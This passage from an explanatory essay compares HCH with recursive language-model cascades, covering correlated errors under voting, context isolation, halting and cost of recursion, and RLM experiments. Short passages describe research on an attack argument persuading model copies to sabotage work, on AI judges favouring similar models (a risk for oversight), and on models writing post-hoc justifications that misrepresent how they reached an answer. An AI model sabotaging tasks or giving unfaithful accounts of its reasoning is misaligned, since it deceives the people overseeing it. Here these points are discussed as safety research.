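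An engineer who agreed with him described projects on which ten people had to explain things to each other constantly. A problem with a laser might be easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, and someone who knew only about lasers would never see that. The engineer thought such a project would fail if the ten people were replaced with a hundred, each with a tenth of the time.

Some replies questioned the comparison with human organizations because copies of one person share the same goals, so they have less reason to compete for credit or hide information. Wentworth answered that people can share a goal without knowing what the others know or what the others' time is worth. He had seen small companies with well-meaning staff have the same problem.

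Wentworth was more receptive to the argument that models can be taught a more elaborate way of working together than people can. Everyone in a human organization has to learn a new procedure, so the effort grows with the number of people. If every node is the same model, its developers need to teach it only once, so they can use a much more elaborate procedure. Wentworth accepted this, but said that a plan that depended on it should make it central and test it on people first. The 2026 systems partly test this idea on models, since developers now train a model to delegate and then use it on many tasks. So far, they have succeeded mostly on tasks whose results can be checked.

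The commenter who made this argument had also predicted that the relay would go badly. He thought ten minutes was too short to explain a hard problem, and said he would have been much more optimistic about thirty. If he is right, the relay shows mainly that the pieces were too small. He also pointed out that HCH could be vastly larger than any real organization. If each node asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a tree with about 2¹⁰⁰ nodes, which could use strategies that no company could carry out. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies usually get worse as they grow, and that he saw no reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes.

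Another defender of HCH suggested that Hugh should pass the question on unchanged to many teams of copies instead of splitting it himself. Some would propose approaches and others would criticize the proposals, with over 99% of the effort spent looking for mistakes. Hugh wouldn't need to limit this effort because he has unlimited copies.

Wentworth doubted that it would work. Suppose Hugh never thinks to ask whether the riverbed can support a bridge. He can ask his copies what he has missed, but they know only what he knows, so they may miss it too. Someone watching the tree wouldn't notice the gap unless they already knew that the question mattered. Wentworth acknowledged that a person thinking alone has the same problem, so his argument doesn't show that a tree must do worse than Hugh would by himself. His opponent expected a careful Hugh to admit when he couldn't find a good way to split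 a question, which would make HCH less useful but not misleading. But Hugh can only admit to gaps that he or one of his copies has noticed.

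## What is copied at each node

Every node in HCH is a copy of Hugh. The copy that estimates the cost of the bridge and the copy that finds out the price of steel have the same knowledge, habits and intentions, and differ only in the question they face. Similarly, most cascades send every call to the same language model, whose parameters (weights) stay fixed while the prompt changes. But the definition of a cascade also allows different models. In the DisCIPL experiments, for example, GPT-4o wrote the programs and a much smaller model wrote the text.

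If every node uses the same answerer, there is only one policy to learn and inspect, where a policy is a rule for responding to any input. Everything in HCH follows from how Hugh responds to a question and his notes. If a cascade sends all its calls to one model, a fault such as misreading price tables could affect any node, and retraining the model may fix all of them at once. The developer still has to test the model with each prompt the program uses, because a model that writes good answers may be bad at checking them.

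The drawback is that the nodes share blind spots. If Hugh wrongly believes that the riverbed is solid rock, so does the copy he asks to check his reasoning.

### Why a vote can't remove a shared error

Self-consistency, which samples many answers and returns the most common one, removes mistakes that happen by chance but not those that nearly every sample makes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, so that all wrong samples agree. Model A is right with probability 0.7 on every question. Model B is right with probability 0.85 on 80% of questions and 0.10 on the other 20%, so its average is also 0.7.

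| Independent samples per question | Majority right, model A | Majority right, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 80% |

Model B's majority vote can't exceed 80% accuracy, because taking more samples makes it more likely to fail on the blind-spot questions. Its accuracy on those questions falls from 10% with a single sample to about 0.03% with a majority vote of 11.

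Model B's samples are independent once the question is fixed. But across questions, one mistake makes another more likely. If the first sample is wrong, the probability that the question is a blind-spot question rises from 20% to 60%, so the probability that the second sample is also wrong rises from 30% to 60%. The correlation between the two errors, ρ, is about 0.43. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula to convert such a correlation into an effective number of independent answers:

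n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eleven samples from model B give about as much information about the average error rate as 2.1 independent samples would, and adding more samples can't raise that figure above 1/ρ, or about 2.3. The figure doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be, which also depends on how the errors are spread across questions.

### Repeated mistakes within one model

Real models behave much like model B. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model's samples agree on a wrong answer in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they used separate runs to estimate how often the model gives each answer, then simulated independent votes with those frequencies. In five models with publicly available weights, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement, so a stable preference for a particular wrong answer was enough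 to explain it.

For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, but only 59% to 78% on problems from AIME, a maths competition. Some of the agreement it didn't reproduce may come from differences between runs, such as their prompts. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different collection process, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4.1 itself differs from the open-weight models.

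On GPQA Diamond, the blind-spot questions can outnumber the others. According to *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting improved accuracy a lot on a few problems.

High agreement isn't a reliable warning sign either. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 53 people on a graduate course collected 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. When at least 80% of the largest model's samples agreed on a GPQA question, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The mid-sized model reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong 36% of the time when it did. Some of the agreement depended on the order of the answer options rather than the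 science.

Longer reasoning can make wrong answers even more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, using the same weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong samples for the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA Diamond, the probability rose from 0.65 to 0.77.

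Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. On a set of maths problems, voting over eight samples gave both reasoning and non-reasoning models about a quarter of the accuracy they were missing. Althoubi also tried weighting votes by various signs of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test reliably beat a plain vote.

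### Shared mistakes across models

A programmer could respond by sending some calls to a different model. There would then no longer be a single policy to inspect, and the calls would be less independent than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed.

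Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the models' accuracy and still found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

More recent work compares pairs of models from the same family or provider with pairs from different ones. The figures below are average correlations between the two models' errors. The first two rows come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026).

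| Test | Same family or provider | Different family or provider |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, science and maths (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder multiple-choice questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Judging which of two responses is better (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The last row covers only leading models, and its same-provider pairs all consist of versions of Google's Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, had an average correlation of 0.56, so as judges the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they tended to err on the same items.

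Some of these shared errors may come from faults in the test, since a wrong label makes every judge that answers correctly look wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among ten weaker open-weight judges, but faulty labels could matter more for models that are nearly always right.

The leading judges' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the open-weight judges' errors. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the open-weight judges also made many more mistakes, and the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

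*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem with voting. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Comparing patterns in models' answers could help a programmer choose a second model that fails differently from the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers to open-ended prompts, since texts with similar patterns compress better together than unrelated ones. After an adjustment for tempting wrong options, the pairs of models with the least similar patterns shared about half as much excess error as the most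 similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such trend. However, even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

Chen's result on joint failure limits any method that picks one model's answer, whether by voting or by sending each question to a suitable model. In one test, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of maths problems, so no such method could have scored above 94.8%. The joint failure rate estimated from correlations between pairs of models was only about 2.3%.

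A tree can in principle exceed this limit, because it can combine subanswers into an answer that no model gave when asked the whole question. This works only if the subquestions avoid the blind spot. If all the copies of Hugh wrongly think the riverbed is solid rock, splitting the cost estimate into more parts won't reveal the mistake, but a soil sample would, because it provides evidence that doesn't come from Hugh. Search and other tools can likewise give a cascade evidence that doesn't come from the model.

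Checking is vulnerable for the same reason as voting. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, models judged whether other models' answers were correct without seeing an answer key. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, and a copy is the most similar model a judge could check.

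HCH has no better protection, since it also gives up the variety found among different people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. By the same formula, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2. A town would get some of that benefit by asking three different engineers about the bridge, but not by asking three copies of Hugh.

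### A person's intentions and a model's training

The calculations above are the same for people and models. The source of a node's behaviour is the more important difference for alignment. HCH is attractive as a definition of Hugh's considered judgment because every copy shares his aims. If a copy finds that the bridge would cost twice as much as expected, it has the same reasons as Hugh to say so.

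A language model's behaviour comes from its training, which usually teaches it first to predict text by many authors and then to give responses that people or other models rate highly. This training may make the model honest and helpful, but calling it many times in a tree does not. If training has taught it to agree with whoever is asking, every node may have that tendency. If a prompt tells the model to answer as Hugh would, its answers may sound like him but lack the care he would take over an unfamiliar question.

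This problem applies directly to Christiano's HCHᴾ, which replaces the perfect imitation of Hugh with a predictor P. Christiano hoped, with some doubt, that HCHᴾ would still reflect the person's considered judgment, provided the person was "suitably prudent and wise".

The condition matters because Hugh consults P before giving the answer that P is supposed to predict. If P's answers mislead him, even a perfect prediction of his answer will repeat his error.

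A human node doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers many copies of himself working on a problem together. He expects them to be "corrigible", meaning honest, cooperative and willing to help notice and correct mistakes. On one day in a million, a copy might still feel an urge to do something destructive. The others could probably outvote it, because such lapses would be rare and independent. But a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work, which Christiano calls an attack, would persuade ten copies who read it. He also warns that a group of well-meaning copies can do harm that none of them intends, for instance if one works out what a user values and another looks for whatever action best serves those values.

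### Keeping the wider context out of each step

Christiano's proposed defence is to split each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person choosing questions at random would come up with Q. One way to choose at random is to think of a larger question and pick one of its subquestions. A subquestion that could come from many larger questions is therefore relatively probable, and so counts as simple. "What does a tonne of steel cost?" could belong to thousands of projects and gives little hint of the bridge.

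Suppose each question has 16 subquestions, and the person uses this method of choosing half the time. A subquestion is then simpler than the original if nobody who sees it could guess the original with probability above 1/32. If every question above some level of complexity splits into simpler ones, and every question below that level is harmless, no copy ever has to read a dangerous question.

Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity, and he did not prove that questions can always be split this way. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but he did not feel safe assuming the same of 10³⁰ questions.

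He also accepted that the method would lose some abilities. A translator who never sees a whole sentence will translate it badly, and after enough splitting the tree may only be able to offer advice such as "consult a dictionary". He hoped that enough copies limited to simple questions could still work out how to use dictionaries, experts and other outside sources.

Ought had a related reason for isolating each step from the wider context. It wanted written reasoning that people could follow, that left out nothing important, and that produced the answer. A model given the whole problem can settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. If the call that estimates the price of steel receives only that question, it can't adjust its estimate to suit a mayor who has said he wants the bridge. Later calls can use the estimate only if they receive it, so the record shows what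 information each step had. The record doesn't show any reasoning that the model does within a call without writing it down.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested part of this argument. It compared three ways of using one model, a relative of Claude 1.3, on 1,200 questions from four sets. One question was whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The paper calls reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

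With chain of thought, the model reasoned through the question in one piece of text. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote and answered subquestions, still in one text. With factored decomposition, it used separate calls to work out what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. None of these calls included the original question. A final call included the question and all the subanswers.

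To test whether the model relied on its written reasoning, researchers inserted a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
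| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The two tests support different parts of the explanation. Most of the increase in changed answers came from writing the reasoning as subquestions, and separate calls added only about 5 points. With wrong suggestions, the improvement came from the separate calls, since subquestions in a single text made the model more susceptible than ordinary chain of thought did. Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought under normal conditions, but about 8 points more accurate after a wrong suggestion. The suggestion still lowered its accuracy by 9.2 points, possibly because the suggestion was in the input to the calls that chose the subquestions and combined the answers.

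The results with inserted mistakes are harder to interpret. If the answer changes, the reasoning had some effect on it, but if it stays the same, the model may have ignored the reasoning or may have noticed the mistake and recovered. A model using chain of thought has more opportunity to recover because it can still see the original question. A tree whose nodes always treat subanswers as correct would score well on this measure and still pass on every error. In a third test, where the correct option was always "A" in the solved examples, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found no clear difference between the three methods.

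Isolation caused some failures. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question, and then repeated them instead of rewording them. Ought's film-review judges similarly couldn't tell from short quotations alone that "kids" was an insult.

Isolation also can't correct errors a model learned in training. It stops the mayor's opinion from reaching the call that estimates the price of steel, but if the model learned a price ten years out of date, every isolated call is likely to give that price.

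## What happens when a call can call itself

HCH puts no limit on the number of copies Hugh can consult, and their answers arrive immediately. A program that makes real model calls has to stop at some point, and every call costs money. Such a program may never halt, may cost far more than its user expected, or may halt cheaply but return a worse answer than a single call would have given. A limit on total cost also prevents endless runs, but a program that is guaranteed to halt can still be very expensive. Neither guarantee improves the program's answers.

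### The Primer's recursive program

Ought's *Recursive amplification*, a chapter of the Primer, deals with halting by means of a depth setting. Slightly simplified, its program looks like this:

```
def answer(question, depth):
    notes = []
    if depth > 0:
        for sub in write_subquestions(question):
            notes.append((sub, answer(sub, depth - 1)))
    return model(question, notes)
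```

At depth 0, the model answers the question directly. At depth 1, it first writes subquestions and answers each directly, then answers the original question with those answers in the prompt. The depth drops by one with each recursive call, so the program halts if every model call does.

If every question gets five subquestions, depth 2 takes 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 calls to answer questions and 1 + 5 = 6 calls to write subquestions. Each further level multiplies the total by about five:

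| Depth | Answering calls | Question-writing calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 37 |
| 3 | 156 | 31 | 187 |
| 4 | 781 | 156 | 937 |

The depth setting alone doesn't determine the number of calls. Ought's *Asking subquestions* prompts the model for two to five subquestions, and if the model returns two each time, depth 2 takes only 10 calls. But the code doesn't enforce the limit of five. It treats every line of the model's reply, even a blank one, as a subquestion, so a reply of 20 lines starts 20 branches. To guarantee a maximum, a programmer has to cut the list off.

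The example in the same chapter shows another weakness, which is that the model can rephrase the original question as a subquestion. For the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?", one of its five subquestions is "How does creatine affect cognition?" This wastes some calls when there is a depth limit, and without one the program might keep returning to the same question forever. Ought includes an exercise in which readers let the model choose between answering and asking another subquestion, remove the limit, and see how deep it goes for different questions.

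In *The Art of Socratic Questioning*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2023) let ChatGPT make a similar choice but kept the limits. The model rated its confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. Unless the rating was high, it wrote subquestions and then tried the question again with their answers as hints. The program capped both the depth and the number of attempts to prevent infinite recursion. When it reached a cap, it accepted the model's answer whatever the confidence rating. Accuracy on maths, physics, chemistry and logic questions was 3 to 5 percentage points higher than with earlier prompting methods.

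### How likely a tree is to finish

A simple invented model shows what can happen without a depth limit. Suppose each call makes two subcalls with probability p and otherwise answers at once. Let q be the probability that a call eventually returns. It returns if it answers at once, or if both of its subcalls return:

q = (1 − p) + p · q²

The solutions are q = 1 and q = (1 − p)/p. The smaller is the probability of halting, for the same reason that a recursive version of HCH computes the least solution of its equation. At p = 0.6, the equation is q = 0.4 + 0.6q², with solutions 2/3 and 1, so one run in three never ends. The program halts with probability 1 only if p is at most 0.5.

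The dividing line is 0.5 because each answer removes one unfinished call and each split adds one. The program halts when no unfinished calls remain, which is certain only if splits are no more likely than answers. *On the Termination Problem for Probabilistic Higher-Order Recursive Programs* (Kobayashi, Dal Lago and Grellois, 2018) uses the same equation as an example, with p as the probability of stopping, and describes the program as a random walk that starts at 1.

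A program is certain to halt only if each call makes at most one subcall on average, so the more subquestions it asks per split, the less often it can split. A program that always asks five subquestions at a time must answer directly at least 80% of the time. *Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (Olmedo, Kaminski and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise calls itself three times. It halts with probability (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%. If it called itself twice instead, it would be certain to halt.

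Certain halting still doesn't mean a bounded cost. In the two-subcall model, the average number of calls N satisfies N = 1 + 2pN, which gives

N = 1 / (1 − 2p)

The expected number of calls is 5 at p = 0.4 and 50 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.5, the program halts with probability one, but the expected number of calls is infinite. Conversely, Olmedo and colleagues prove that a program with a finite expected running time halts with probability one, provided it contains no command that aborts it.

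The average length of a run also doesn't show how common very long runs are. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Unbounded Recursion* (Brázdil, Kiefer and colleagues, 2010) proves that the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length if the expected running time is finite, and much more slowly if it is infinite. In the two-subcall model, about one run in 500 makes more than 100 calls at p = 0.4. At p = 0.5, about one in 12 does, and about one in 125 makes more than 10,000.

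This makes it easier to choose when to stop a run. At p = 0.6, the runs that finish take five calls on average, as they do at p = 0.4. A run that is still going after 100 calls has a more than 99% chance of never finishing, so stopping there loses very few answers. Brázdil and colleagues suggest using such thresholds to interrupt programs that should halt but are not guaranteed to.

These results cover programs with a fixed, finite set of procedures and fixed probabilities. An algorithm can decide whether such a program halts with probability one. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (2012) presents an efficient way to approximate the halting probability for a closely related class. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that if procedures can take other procedures as input, no algorithm can always decide whether a program halts with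 probability one.

A language model's probability p of splitting a question depends on how the question is worded, and there is no limit on how many different questions can come up. If the subquestions get easier, p falls at deeper levels, and the tree may be small even if the model always splits the first few questions. If the model keeps rewording the question about creatine, p may stay high at every level. The average splitting rate over a whole run could therefore be misleading.

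### Keeping errors from adding up

Suppose the program runs at depth 2 with five subquestions per question, and all 37 calls have to succeed. If each one succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.99³⁷, or about 69%. At depth 3, with 187 calls, that probability falls to 15%, and at depth 4 to less than 0.01%.

The calculation is pessimistic, because some mistakes do no harm. A poor answer to "What is cognition?" might not change the conclusion about creatine, and the final call can ignore a subanswer that looks doubtful. Ought's taxonomy likewise says that one worker's wrong answer spoils the result only if the workers who use it are not careful enough. But more calls mean more chances for one to fail, so Ought concludes that "we need to amplify reliability along with capability".

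One way to do this is to make every call three times and use the majority answer. Even if wrong answers always agree, a step then fails only when at least two of its three calls are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.0003. The program makes 111 calls, and all 37 steps succeed about 99% of the time. Using the same 111 calls for three complete runs and voting on the final answer succeeds only 77% of the time, because each run has 37 chances to go wrong before the vote. Neither kind of vote removes mistakes that the model makes consistently.

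*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right would almost certainly make a mistake before finishing.

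The researchers used a separate step for each move. A call to GPT-4.1 mini received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling until one reply was k votes ahead of every other. If a reply is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

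With p = 0.999 and k = 3, a step fails about once in a billion times, and the whole puzzle succeeds about 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.99, the same margin gives only a 34% chance of success, but k = 4 raises it to about 99%. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs slightly more computation per step.

The system used k = 3 and solved the puzzle without a mistake. It also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the reasoning in such replies tended to be confused. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong.

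Discarding long or badly formatted replies mattered mainly because errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. Both were wrong much more often when the system accepted long replies and repaired their formatting. One step took 18 rounds to settle.

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not find one. The prompt contained a strategy that works for any even number of disks, and the steps formed a chain, as in Ought's iteration scheme. No call had to invent a subquestion or decide when to stop. The votes also relied on exact matches between replies, which are easy to get when each reply is a move in a puzzle.

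### When splitting a question helps

A deeper tree can do worse than a shallow one even when each step is reliable. In another invented example, the model answers a hard question correctly 60% of the time. Splitting the question into five subquestions takes seven calls: one to write the subquestions, five to answer them and one to combine the answers. If all seven have to succeed, the result is right 70% of the time when each call succeeds 95% of the time, but only 48% of the time when each succeeds 90% of the time.

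The break-even point is about 93%. It is higher for a second level of splitting. If the model already answers a subquestion correctly 95% of the time, splitting that subquestion helps only if each of the seven new calls succeeds more than 99.3% of the time. More depth can therefore make the answer worse once the questions are easy enough to answer directly.

An early system met this standard for arithmetic. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Recursion of Thought*, trained models to write a special marker to solve a subproblem in a separate context. To add 408 and 351, the model first works out 8 + 1, then passes 40 + 35 to another context, where it splits the sum into 0 + 5 and 4 + 3. Each answer replaces the marker in the calling context, and the model continues from there.

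The purpose was to solve problems whose written steps were too long for the model to read at once. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 were nearly perfect at adding 48-digit numbers and multiplying 16-digit ones. A model with only 536,000 parameters learned to multiply 32-digit numbers.

A single problem could contain hundreds or thousands of subproblems, so Lee and Kim estimated that the model had to get more than 99.9% of them right. Several ways of prompting GPT-3 without training did not reach this accuracy. The training data showed the models exactly when and how to split each problem, following methods from school arithmetic. The models also didn't learn to solve longer problems than those in their training data, so a model trained on 8-digit multiplication could not multiply 16-digit numbers.

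### Recursive Language Models

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applies recursion to long documents without prescribing how to split them. The system, called an RLM, stores the user's text as a variable in a Python environment. The top-level model initially sees only a short description of the text, including its length and first few words. It writes code that can inspect parts of the text and call a model on any piece of it, including inside a loop. Like a worker with pointers in Ought's scheme, the model can handle a text too long for it to read in full.

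The main loop runs until the model sets a variable containing the final answer, so the basic algorithm isn't guaranteed to halt. The experiments limited the recursion depth. At depth 0, the model can write code but not call other models. At depth 1, it can make ordinary model calls, and at greater depths those calls can be RLMs with their own environments. In the GPT-5 experiments, the smaller GPT-5 mini handled the subcalls, so the nodes were not all copies of one model.

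The table gives scores out of 100 on four tasks. CodeQA questions are about the contents of large code repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus questions require piecing together facts from 1,000 documents. OOLONG questions depend on nearly every line of a text, and OOLONG-Pairs questions depend on nearly every pair of entries.

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
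| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
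| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement over the model alone comes from keeping the text in a variable, which already happens at depth 0. Recursion adds the most on OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5's score rose at every level, although this test has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder scored lower at depth 3 than at depth 1 on three of the four tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, of which Qwen3-Coder made many more than GPT-5. At greater depths the subcalls also had to write code, so there were more opportunities to fail.

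Greater depth didn't necessarily cost much more. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5's average cost per question was $0.33 at depth 1 and $0.39 at depth 3. But some runs were very expensive. On OOLONG at depth 2, the average was $1.10 and the standard deviation $3.25. The median RLM run was cheaper than the median call to the model alone, but a few runs where the model had trouble finding an answer pushed the average above it. Zhang and colleagues leave the risk of "exploding sub-call costs" to future work.

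GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of a set of long reasoning problems, and an RLM with depth 1 solved 50.6%. On the maths problems among them, though, the RLM solved only 5.6%, compared with 26.0% for the model alone. When the prompt included hints on how to split the problems into subcalls, the RLM's rate for maths rose to 32.0% and its overall rate to 65.6%.

### A replication and a theoretical result

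In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) ran the RLM code with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One task was to find a phrase hidden in a long text, and the other was OOLONG.

| Model and task | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K2, hidden phrase | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
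| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

The second level never improved the score and took much longer. DeepSeek needed 3.6 seconds on average to find a hidden phrase by itself, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one run at depth 2, the model was asked about "magic numbers" in the text but listed those of nuclear physics, which it knew from training. In another, it spent more than 12 minutes writing out its working and never gave the answer in the required form.

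These results are weaker evidence than they look. Each score comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the drop from 85% to 70% amounts to three questions. Wang found that DeepSeek had worked out the answers on OOLONG but scored zero because it wrapped them in long explanations that the scoring program didn't accept. The rise to 42.1% therefore doesn't show that recursion improved its reasoning. Kimi K2's results are clearer on this point, since it did well on OOLONG without recursion and worse with it.

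In theory, deep recursion greatly expands the range of problems a model can solve. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model that can only write text, open a new context for a subtask, and return an answer to the context above. Let S be the amount of text the model has to see at once. If S is at least the length of the input, deep recursion can solve any problem solvable in time exponential in S. A model that works in a single context and summarizes its notes as it goes can solve only problems that need about S memory, and constant-depth recursion is enough to match it.

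The proof resembles the proof that weak HCH can solve every problem in EXP, with each context working out one value in a simulated computation. The number of levels may be exponential, and the program may work out the same value many times unless it can store and reuse answers. The theorem also assumes that each call follows its instructions correctly. If the recursion never returns, the model's output is undefined. Yang and colleagues limited the number of iterations in their experiments.

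They add that recursion doesn't help a model find something in a text it can't read, because some call still has to receive the relevant passage. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect deeper recursion to help find a hidden phrase, so that task is a poor test of what depth can add.

### Proving that a program halts and what it costs

Two papers from 2026 restrict recursion so that its cost can be known in advance. One of them, *λ_A*, presents a small formal language for agents in which every recursive definition carries a limit n. A program makes at most n passes, provided each call to a model or tool finishes, and it costs at most n times its most expensive call. An agent limited to 20 steps, with calls at $0.01 each, can therefore spend at most $0.20.

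This bound applies to loops and not to trees, because the proof assumes that each pass leads to at most one more. If each pass could lead to two, a limit of 20 levels would allow 2²⁰ − 1 passes, and the maximum cost would be about $10,500 instead of $0.20. A tree needs a limit on the total number of calls, such as the shared budgets in Ought's taxonomy.

In *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) obtain guarantees for a tree by taking control of its structure away from the model. Their system, λ-RLM, keeps the long text in a variable as an RLM does, but instead of having the model write code, it combines a few fixed operations, such as splitting a text, applying a model to each piece, filtering the pieces and merging the results. An ordinary program sets in advance the number of parts k to split each text into and the maximum length τ for a single model call.

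Every piece is shorter than the text it came from, so the splitting has to end. A text of n tokens needs

d = ⌈log_k(n/τ)⌉

levels, where the brackets mean rounding up. The program makes kᵈ + 1 model calls, one for each of the smallest pieces and one at the start to identify the type of task. For a text of a million tokens that splits in half each time, with τ = 32,000, this gives five levels and 33 calls. The figure is exact only if the program reads every piece and merges the results without a model. Some of the system's plans skip irrelevant pieces, and others use an extra model call to combine the results.

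Roy and colleagues also prove a minimum for the accuracy, but it falls as the text gets longer. If the answer depends on every piece, every call has to be right. With 99% accuracy per call and perfect merging, the guaranteed accuracy is 72% for 32 pieces and 53% for 64. This decline is exponential, because the number of pieces appears in the exponent, though the paper mistakenly calls it a power law. If each query depends on only one piece, the accuracy stays at 99% however long the text is.

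In experiments with nine models and four tasks, λ-RLM was more accurate than an ordinary RLM in 29 of 36 comparisons and 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast. The weakest models, which are the most likely to write faulty code, gained the most in average accuracy, up to 21.9 percentage points. For these tasks, a fixed way of splitting the text was usually better than letting the model choose.

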